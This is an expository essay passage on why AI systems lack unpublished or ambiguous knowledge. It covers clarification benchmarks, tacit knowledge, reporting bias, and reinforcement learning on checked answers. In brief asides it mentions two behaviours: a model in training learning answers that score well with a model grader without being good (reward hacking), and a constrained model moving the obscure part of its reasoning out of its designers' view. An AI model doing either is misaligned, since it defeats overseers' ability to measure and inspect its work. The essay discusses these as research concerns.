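In Chinese, the same sentence can mean that a man performed an operation or that he had one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 Chinese sentences with this and other kinds of ambiguity, along with unambiguous rewrites. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones with 65.6 percent accuracy. A classifier with 109 million parameters reached 94.7 percent after training on part of the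 dataset, though it may have learned to recognize the annotators' rewriting style as well as ambiguity.

DeepSeek-R1's score on a measure that weights ambiguous and clear sentences equally rose from 63 to 87 out of 100 when its prompt included similar examples with answers. Part of its difficulty may have been working out what the annotators counted as ambiguous. But without such examples, it found only about 40 percent of the meanings the annotators had listed, even when told that a sentence was ambiguous. A system that detects an unclear request but misses the intended meaning may ask the wrong question. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, the model needed to find out who had cried but asked why the person had cried.

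In May 2026, Mo, Lu and colleagues published a larger Chinese test in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. They assembled 5,712 short sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous, and tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. When the models had to answer immediately, yes or no, whether the text was ambiguous, the most accurate, with 14 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 58 percent. Reasoning before answering made most models less biased towards one answer, but the task remained hard. Qwen3-32B sometimes listed both readings of a phrase, dismissed the less common one, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

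Mo and colleagues also had models translate each sentence into English 50 times. One Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base model Qwen2.5-7B used the first reading in 40 percent of its translations and the second in 42 percent. The version its developers had trained further to follow instructions used the first reading every time. After further training of the same kind, Qwen2.5-14B used the second reading every time.

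The smaller base model had evidently learned both readings from pre-training on text, and further training then stopped one of them from appearing. In every model, translations of ambiguous sentences varied more on average than translations of clear ones, but the difference was generally larger in base models. If this holds for larger systems, a model may fail to notice ambiguity because of how developers trained it to answer, even when its pre-training text contained what it needed.

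Apart from DeepSeek-R1 and one large Qwen 3 model, these were small or medium-sized open models, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. Judging sentences out of context is also a linguist's task, and whether the system asks for clarification matters more to someone who has made an unclear request.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Suppose a system thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has chosen the wrong reading. Redoing the work would take 60 minutes, and asking would take 5. If it goes ahead, the expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so it should ask. In general, if p is the chance of a wrong reading, R is the cost of redoing the work and A is the cost of asking, then asking is better when

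pR > A, or p > A/R.

In this case A/R is 5/60, so it is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above about 8 percent.

The calculation assumes that the question will uncover any misunderstanding. If it has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, the average time lost is 5 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 minutes, which is still less than the 18 minutes lost without asking. But if the person won't reply until tomorrow, waiting may waste more time than the mistake would. If the work can't be undone, as when a system is about to permanently delete someone's files, it should ask even if it is almost certain what the person meant.

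A system also needs a good estimate of p. If its training taught it only one reading of a request, it will estimate p as close to zero and never ask. If the true chance of error is 30 percent, it will lose an average of 18 minutes per request.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Software is convenient for testing this choice because a computer can check whether the finished program works. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". They kept only tasks that models solved at most 5 percent of the time without the missing details. They gave agents a tool for asking questions, which supplied a detail if the question was about one of the gaps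 and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database queries, all details given | Database queries, able to ask | Software repairs, all details given | Software repairs, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
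| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The agents could do most of the work but rarely found out everything they needed to know. The two GPT models asked about few of the missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 percent of them in the database tasks, but overlooking one was enough to make an attempt fail. A moderate tendency to overlook details can therefore produce low scores. If an agent finds each of four missing details with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it finds all four about 14 percent of the time (0.61⁴). With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36 percent of the time, close to the 39.3 percent that Claude achieved.

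Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude could read the request but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it uncovered fell from 61 to 11 percent. Similarly, a villager's system might not discover that it needs the intake pipe's diameter until it has worked out that the pipe needs a screen.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for asking relevant questions and finding the gaps. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on one type of task helped with the other. This supports the middle version of the claim, which allows this kind of practice.

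The models in the table date from early 2026. In October, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, and another AI model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The agent then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run starting from the same conversation, it answered questions about what the client wanted.

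GPT-6 Astra did best, with answers that earned 87.5 percent of the available marks and software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 projects. Claude Opus 5 completed 63 projects, and the weakest of the nine models completed 39. Models that understood the client better generally built more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. This doesn't show that understanding caused the success, since a more capable model may be better at both.

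Clearer instructions don't prevent every failure either. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) adapted existing programming tasks so that a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way. This roughly halved the share of tasks that the strongest models solved. The models seldom failed only because they lacked information; they also forgot earlier requirements, introduced bugs, and broke working code as the feedback accumulated.

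The simulated clients in these tests knew what they wanted and answered whenever an agent asked. A real client may be unavailable, change their mind or never have thought about the question. The tests are therefore probably too easy in this respect, although a real client might also offer a detail the agent hadn't asked for.

### Drexler's graphs of meanings

Asking helps with one request at a time. In 2021 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a form of stored knowledge that would be less ambiguous. AI systems would share what they know as "quasilinguistic neural representations" instead of sentences. Each representation is a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Every point carries a vector, a list of numbers that a model has learned.

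The vectors take the place of words. A pump seal and a seal on a Scottish beach share a word but would have different vectors. A vector can also be more specific than any word. Drexler's example is the human face, which a model can describe with about 100 numbers in far more detail than a writer could in a sentence. The links take the place of grammar. In the sentence about the telescope, a link would connect the telescope to either the woman or the act of seeing, so a system reading the graph would not have to guess.

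Drexler expected such graphs to support a very large common store of knowledge. Large language models had memorised details such as telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi, and he thought it implausible that the parameters of an enormous model were the best place to keep them. A smaller model could handle language and common sense and look up such details in the store. It would search for vectors similar to those in its question, so the wording would not have to match. Other programs could compare entries, correct mistakes and combine related facts. If the store held the pump manual and the geological survey in this form, "sand" would have similar vectors in both, which might make it easier to connect hard pumping to worn seals.

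Someone still has to convert the original sentences into graphs. If a repair log contains only "seal gone again", the converter must either choose one reading and risk a precise but false entry, or record several readings with their probabilities. Recording several is more honest, but it leaves the graph as uncertain as the sentence. The proposal can prevent new ambiguity when machines write for each other, but it cannot recover details that the original writer left out.

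One reader of the proposal asked for a mathematical definition, because Drexler had not shown how his graphs would generalise both formal logic and natural language. Another pointed out that meanings drift in both human languages and neural networks. If a model's vectors change as it learns, old entries may no longer mean what they did.

A third objection concerned Drexler's hope that people could inspect and edit the store. A model that learns to do useful things will use whatever representations help, including ones that people can't understand. If its designers force it to keep its knowledge in tidy graphs, it may move the obscure part of its reasoning somewhere they have not constrained. Drexler replied that he pictured many specialised systems sharing the store, each with only the resources its task required, rather than one all-purpose agent.

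Parts of the idea now exist. Language models commonly search outside collections by comparing vectors, but they usually retrieve ordinary text. Microsoft's GraphRAG, from 2024, uses a language model to turn documents into a graph of people, places and other things, but the descriptions in the graph are still in words. Meta's Large Concept Model, also from 2024, predicts the next sentence as a single vector rather than word by word. OpenCog Hyperon, which Goertzel and colleagues described in 2023, combines graphs of knowledge with neural learning. None of these is a shared store that many different AI systems write to and correct, which was the most ambitious part of the proposal.

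### What a formal statement leaves open

Formal languages remove ambiguity more thoroughly than Drexler's graphs would. In Lean, every statement has exactly one meaning. The sentence about students and problems therefore needs two different translations. Let S(s, p) mean that student s solved problem p, and let vertical bars count the members of a set. The first reading is that for every student s,

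|{p : S(s, p)}| ≠ 2,

and the second is that

|{p : no student solved p}| = 2.

If every student solves all five problems in an exam, the first statement is true and the second is false. Lean can check a proof of either one, but it can't determine which one the teacher meant. A translator who picks the wrong reading can end up with a correct proof of the wrong statement.

A translator can make mistakes even when the original sentence is clear. For example, Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A translator who forgets this convention may write a formula that looks right but means something else. Mathematicians therefore need to review the formal statement as well as run the proof through a checker.

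Formalising a famous conjecture is worth the effort because mathematicians can vet the statement once and use it for every attempted proof. Most practical requests come up only once, and the person making them may not have decided what they want in enough detail to formalise it. To turn "get the water running for good" into a test, someone would have to choose a rate of flow, a number of years and an acceptable number of breakdowns. A program could then check a design against those numbers in a simulation, but only the villagers could say whether the numbers were right.

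## Knowledge that was never published, from 2023

When a villager says which seal has failed, the system learns something it could not have read on any web page. Some critics think that much of the knowledge people use to solve problems is of this kind, so more text would not supply it. The journalist Timothy Lee argued this in late 2023 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. In his view, an AI system is limited by the amount of useful knowledge in its training data, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of that.

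### Two hundred textbooks

Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the limits of what physicists know after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not make her superhuman at physics, because they mostly repeat the first 20. If each book covered a random 30 percent of everything in physics textbooks, the first 20 would leave out only 0.7²⁰ of it, or about 0.08 percent. Reading all 200 would still not teach her a fact that no textbook contains.

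Language models learn far less from each document than people do, but Lee expected them to improve. If they did, the forecast shortage of text might not matter. He still expected performance on many tasks to level off around human level, because the models would have reached the limits of human knowledge. Going further would take trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

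The forecast has been inaccurate in mathematics, where AI systems have since proved results that no person had. But mathematics needs no new observations, so those proofs are weak evidence about filaments. The textbook example also leaves out undiscovered public knowledge. More books give more chances to find it, because the first 20 books make 190 pairs to compare, while all 200 make 19,900.

Lee added that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not interchangeable. Knowing about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, so he expected the best AI for rocket design to come from companies that already build rockets, or from their partners. Much of what such companies know is in private databases and employees' heads. He compared people who expect a single all-powerful AI to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945.

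### Hayek's shipper and Polanyi's cyclist

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends on scientific knowledge and also on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The shipper needs to know which ship has room this week, which isn't part of any general theory of shipping. A planning office would receive statistics that lump together things that differ in location and quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

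He thought that prices pass on just enough of this scattered knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. A system that can read prices could also learn from them that tin is scarce, but not which ship has room to carry some.

Hayek's objection applies only partly to AI, because a chatbot can read one villager's message about one pump, whereas a planning office had to work from totals. It applies more strongly to what a model learned in training, because the training data ends at some date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes, and text written before a change can't record it.

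Some knowledge stays unwritten even when its owner would gladly share it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this in an article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and later in a book, *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, or while believing a wrong explanation. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. Medical students can memorise symptoms from a textbook and still have to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like.

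Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many details while attending to something else. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while he watches the ball, and misses if he looks at the bat instead. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can uncover some of these details, and that teachers can pass on skills with the help of words. But he thought the pupil must discover for himself whatever the teacher could not say.

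Polanyi counted speaking among these skills, which makes it harder to use his theory against text-trained systems. Few people can state the rules of grammar they follow, yet language models learned to write grammatically without a list of rules, from the enormous number of sentences people have written on the Web. Text can therefore teach a tacit skill when using that skill produces writing, which riding a bicycle does not.

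### Lasers that nobody built from papers

Even technical papers can leave out knowledge needed to reproduce the work they describe. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser. The sociologist Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and also interviewed people at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

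Some physicists held back details on purpose. One told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. In other cases, the people with a working laser did not know which details mattered. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which was then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

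Laboratories also passed on unhelpful advice. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A laboratory that tried to achieve that precision could not. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins believed that all knowledge depends in part on tacit rules that may be impossible to state. His interviews don't prove so strong a claim, because secrecy and ignorance explain many of the failures. By the time he wrote, a journal had published an unusually complete guide, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. The laboratory's staff began by telephoning the guide's authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether the staff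 would succeed.

Collins later studied a similar puzzle, in which physicists in Moscow had measured how long a small sapphire cylinder kept vibrating and Western laboratories could not repeat the result for about twenty years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed this partly to missing tacit knowledge, which he defined as things that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into words, formulas or diagrams. This definition includes both knowledge that someone could still write down and knowledge that no one can, and more text could give a text-trained system only the first kind.

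### What people leave out

Some facts are missing from text because everybody knows them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked at Google's counts from a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. People "were late" about 15 times as often as they "were on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States motorcycle travel had about 650 times as many crashes per mile. A program that assumed events happen as often as text mentions them would conclude that murder is more common than breathing.

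Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias and described ways around it. Writers often take for granted what they don't state. Someone who complains that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

Large models seem to overcome some reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", and a small language model named green as the usual colour of bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested larger text-only models on 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside each object's name was right 44 percent of the time. After five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82 percent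 of the time and Google's PaLM 81 percent. Longer passages may have stated some of the colours outright, so the models may not have had to infer them all.

Other results are less encouraging. Impossible events rarely appear in text, so models learn to rate them as improbable. But according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), reporting bias makes it harder for models to separate likely events from merely unlikely ones, because people write so much about unusual things. This matters for diagnosis, where an AI adviser trained on accounts of every strange way a pump can fail must still favor the ordinary explanation, which is usually right.

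Physical skill is missing from Internet text for the reason Polanyi gave. A mechanic can feel when a seal has seated properly and when to stop tightening a bolt before its thread strips. A manual can give the correct torque, which helps someone with a torque wrench, but it can't convey that feel.

People also seldom publish failures. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did nothing, and the group gave up without finding out why. Missing reports of failures can mislead a system as well as leave gaps in its knowledge. Suppose that 20 villages try a new coating for their pump seals, it works in three, and only those three write about it. A model that predicts published reports perfectly will correctly predict that the next report describes a success, even though the coating fails in 17 of the 20 villages.

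Companies keep other knowledge secret because it is worth money. The maker of the seal may know which rubber compound survives sandy water but publish only a part number. A model could then recommend the part but not help anyone make a substitute.

Hayek wrote about knowledge of local conditions. For example, only the family living beside a well may know how far its water drops in August. The fact isn't secret, and they could state it in a sentence, but they have never had a reason to publish it.

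Finally, some preferences become known only when people choose. Villagers might sincerely say they would pay more for a reliable pump, then refuse when someone comes to collect the money. Until that visit, nobody can record who paid. Lee makes the same point about start-ups, which release a rough product early because asking customers what they want is unreliable.

### Advice without a record

Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) combines several of these gaps into one argument. Reed is responding to people who expect AI systems to become superhuman at nearly everything soon after they can do AI research by themselves, without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks such a system would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at anything outside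 them.

He assumes that nobody becomes good at most things without practice. He thinks AI systems have uneven abilities because they became good at what they could practise. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to work as lawyers. He also cites a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, where one engineer may spend a week correcting a single weakness in a model. He argues that this work would be unnecessary if practice in one area carried over easily to others.

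Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data for practising most tasks. The Internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice about most tasks, but no record of the steps someone took to do them. Many texts explain how to negotiate, for example, but very few record a whole negotiation move by move. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His main exception is code, because a published program is what a programmer has to produce.

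Reed argues that better methods for learning more from each document, often proposed as a solution, won't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He asks readers to imagine how slowly AI would have learned to program without an Internet full of code. He thinks most other tasks lack such data today.

Reed argues that simulated practice wouldn't fill the gap either, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Even in programming, the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on one well-known test. For tasks that depend on a market, the missing data includes preferences that people have not yet revealed. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to collect the data by working in the real economy, which takes time.

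Reed calls his claim about the companies' data partly a guess, and some of his evidence is anecdotal. He says that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, though he doesn't report any games. He also describes losing at Twilight Imperium, another board game, after weeks of reading strategy threads, because his plans rarely last beyond the first few minutes.

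### How far the exceptions go

Code only partly fits the contrast between records and descriptions. A public repository contains finished programs and a history of changes, but rarely shows how a programmer worked through a bug. Published proofs leave out even more, since mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts. Models still became good at writing both code and proofs, partly by practicing on problems that a computer can check. Finished work can evidently be enough to learn from if there is also a way to test new attempts.

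That makes the exception much larger than programming. Translations, contracts, lesson plans and essays are all finished work in text form, and many are public. Reed adds in a note some marketing, communications and legal work, which AI companies need for their own business and can therefore learn from in-house. A large share of the intellectual work an AGI would have to do also ends in a document. However, such documents are harder to check than programs, because a computer can't run a contract to see whether it will hold up in court.

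Public text also records some tasks as people do them. On a repair forum, someone describes a fault, others suggest causes, and the first person sometimes comes back to say which suggestion worked. Court transcripts show lawyers questioning witnesses. The chess models trained on Lichess games support Reed's principle, since they had records of play without commentary. But those records were public and had nothing to do with code.

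Reed's comparison with zero is also too strong for most tasks. Neither the pump manual nor the geological survey describes anyone repairing a pump, but a reader could combine them to find a likely reason the seals fail. When descriptions contain even a little relevant information, a better learner can get more out of it. Practice may also carry over between tasks better than Reed allows, as it did between software repairs and database queries when a model learned to ask about missing details. However, those two tasks are similar, so the result gives little evidence about whether practice in programming would help with plumbing.

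One reader of the essay suggested instead that a model might begin to generalise at an unpredictable threshold, since neural networks sometimes improve suddenly after long training with little visible progress. The reader also suggested that industries where companies can easily introduce AI might supply enough data cheaply. On this second point, the reader largely accepts Reed's account and disputes only how long the process will take.

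Reed's argument is strongest for preferences that people reveal only by choosing, because a system can't learn them from text, however well it reads. But his conclusion is about a system that becomes superhuman at everything while confined to a data centre. A system that only has to match a skilled person, and can talk to the people it is helping, needs much less unpublished knowledge.

### Novices in a laboratory

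*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much AI advice helps beginners with work that is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the Internet without AI, and 77 to use the Internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

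The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

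Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 percent. People with AI also got further through the procedures on average. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

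At least some of the participants' difficulty came from knowledge that can be written down, rather than from tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which takes clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55 percent of the group without AI succeeded, as did 69 percent of the group with it. Participants had much more trouble with a task that required choosing the right materials and analysing sequences, and the models often gave wrong answers on it.

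Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video isn't public text, and watching someone handle a flask may teach things that a written description can't. The successes without AI are still evidence against the strongest reading of Polanyi and Collins, because beginners learned a hands-on skill from published material and their own repeated attempts, with no teacher present.

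The trial doesn't settle what a text-trained AGI could do. Both groups could read the same public text, so the comparison measures what the models added to it. The models were from mid-2025, which makes them well out of date, and they had trained on images as well as text. The trial also tested how well people worked with an AI assistant, not how well AI systems could do the work themselves. The way people used the models may explain some of the lost benefit, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells.

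### Asking, inferring and working around gaps

Much knowledge is unwritten only because nobody asked for it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found such a gap in models that learn from captioned pictures. People rarely write captions that count things or say which object is to the left of another. The researchers estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one collection of about two billion actually described such positions. Larger models and more captions did not make up for the omission. But caption writers given more detailed instructions mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs. Models trained on captions written to include such details also improved.

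This remedy works for knowledge that seemed too obvious to write down or that nobody happened to record. It works less well when experts don't know what matters, as with the laser builders who ignored their transformers. Someone also has to decide what to ask about and pay for the answers.

A system can learn about local conditions by asking someone who is there, and it may need only a few questions. Suppose public text leaves eight equally likely causes for a pump's failure. Three yes-or-no questions can identify the right one if each splits the remaining causes in half (2³ = 8). The world contains far more local facts than any library could hold, but a single problem may depend on only three of them. The system must already know enough to list the eight causes, and text is a good source of that general knowledge. Questions are a poor way to recover a secret rubber recipe, because the person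 at the pump doesn't know it either.

Sometimes a system can do without the missing fact, as Nick Bostrom suggested when Lee interviewed him in October 2023. If one design depends on a precise measurement of a material, a more intelligent designer might choose another that works across a wide range of values. In the village, this could mean fitting an intake screen and a seal that tolerates grit, without measuring how much sand is in the well. Lee still thinks that a good idea is a small part of a useful invention, and that most of the work is building and testing it. A pump made of standard parts may need little testing, but a new kind of machine would need more.

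Human experts also start without local facts. A mechanic on her first visit knows nothing about this well, and Hayek remarked on how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training. If ignorance of local conditions ruled out a text-trained system, it would also rule out every newly arrived engineer. The mechanic does have manual practice on other pumps, which the system lacks and a villager following its instructions may lack too. She will also remember this well, while a system without lasting memory will have to ask about the sand again at the next breakdown.

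## Learning by trial, and results on real work, from 2024

A mechanic who fits the wrong seal finds out within weeks and chooses differently next time, but a model trained once on a fixed body of text gets no such correction. Since 2024, AI companies have relied increasingly on training in which models attempt problems and learn from the results. Researchers have also begun testing the finished models on work that clients pay for.

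### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will not surpass human knowledge by learning from human data alone. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but argue that new theorems and technologies are not yet in anything people have written. They also think developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system.

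They want systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data a system generates by acting and observing the results. One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program.

Much of the argument depends on where rewards come from. Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the consequences of an action. If a system suggests a cake recipe and an expert scores it just by reading it, the system can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would have tasted better. It could learn this if somebody baked the cake and reported how it tasted. A villager who types that the new seals lasted a year also provides a grounded reward, even though the report is only a line of text.

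They also argue that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, a system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

This last claim is too strong, because a system can draw conclusions from published text that no reader has drawn, as Swanson did with fish oil. But it took a trial to show which Raynaud's patients the fish oil helped, so Silver and Sutton's argument holds there. Their argument is also about surpassing people, and matching a skilled mechanic is a lower bar. If they are right that imitation can produce competence, it could get a system much of the way there.

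Much of the essay is a proposal, including its sketches of health assistants and science agents. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems trained by trial mastered games with exact rules but didn't extend that success to open-ended problems. They expect the next systems to do better by combining such training with the broad competence that models get from human data, so their plan still uses text.

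### How DeepSeek trained a model on checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. A program could check the answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The model got no worked solutions to imitate. The company called the result R1-Zero.

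For each question, the model writes a group of separate attempts, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The training program then calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a sum and gets two right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable, in proportion to their advantages. DeepSeek limits the size of each change and adds a penalty for differing too much from a recent version of the model.

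A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare, about +2.65 if only one of the eight attempts is right. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore builds on correct answers that the model already produces occasionally.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts at each question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent, by the same logic as Condorcet's majority vote. The attempts also grew longer, and the model began to check its steps and try alternatives, which DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to do.

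R1-Zero fits the middle version of the claim, and the checks added very little information. The model made about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 × 32 × 16), and marking each one right or wrong adds at most one bit, so the total is less than a megabyte. The pre-training text, at four bytes per token, was about 60 terabytes.

The training also depended on fast feedback. If each step had required a two-week test of a pump seal, 10,400 steps would have taken 400 years, even with 512 pumps tested at once. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had no reliable automatic check. It could use another model to score the answers, but a model in training may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. For such tasks, DeepSeek therefore relied on examples prepared by people and kept the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. This fits Reed's argument that models become good at what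 they can practise.

### What practice adds to the base model

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that practice taught it new ways to reason. Or the base model could already solve the problems, and practice only made it do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

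pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time will usually look incapable after one attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

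Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 of these hard problems, and the trained model did so for 23. In programming, a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions on the two problems the researchers examined.

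This result is encouraging about what models can learn from text, though it looks bad for reinforcement learning. If the base models could already solve the problems, they must have learned how in pre-training. (Some of the Qwen models' pre-training text was mathematics written by other models rather than people.) But anyone using a base model needs some way to recognise the right answer among 256, and a villager can't test 256 repairs. Practice that turns a rare correct diagnosis into the usual one is therefore valuable even if it adds no new ability.

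### Problems that only the trained model solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that losses during ordinary training hide some of its gains. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using eight attempts per question, and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could previously solve, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

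Their explanation is that once a model gets even one of eight attempts right, it is almost certain to succeed within 256. More training on that question can't improve pass@256 and only narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training questions, accuracy on a single attempt barely moved, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers updated the model only on questions where all eight attempts had failed, it beat the base model within 256 attempts on difficult tests. (Wrong answers score −1 in their setup, so the model can learn from a question even if every attempt fails.)

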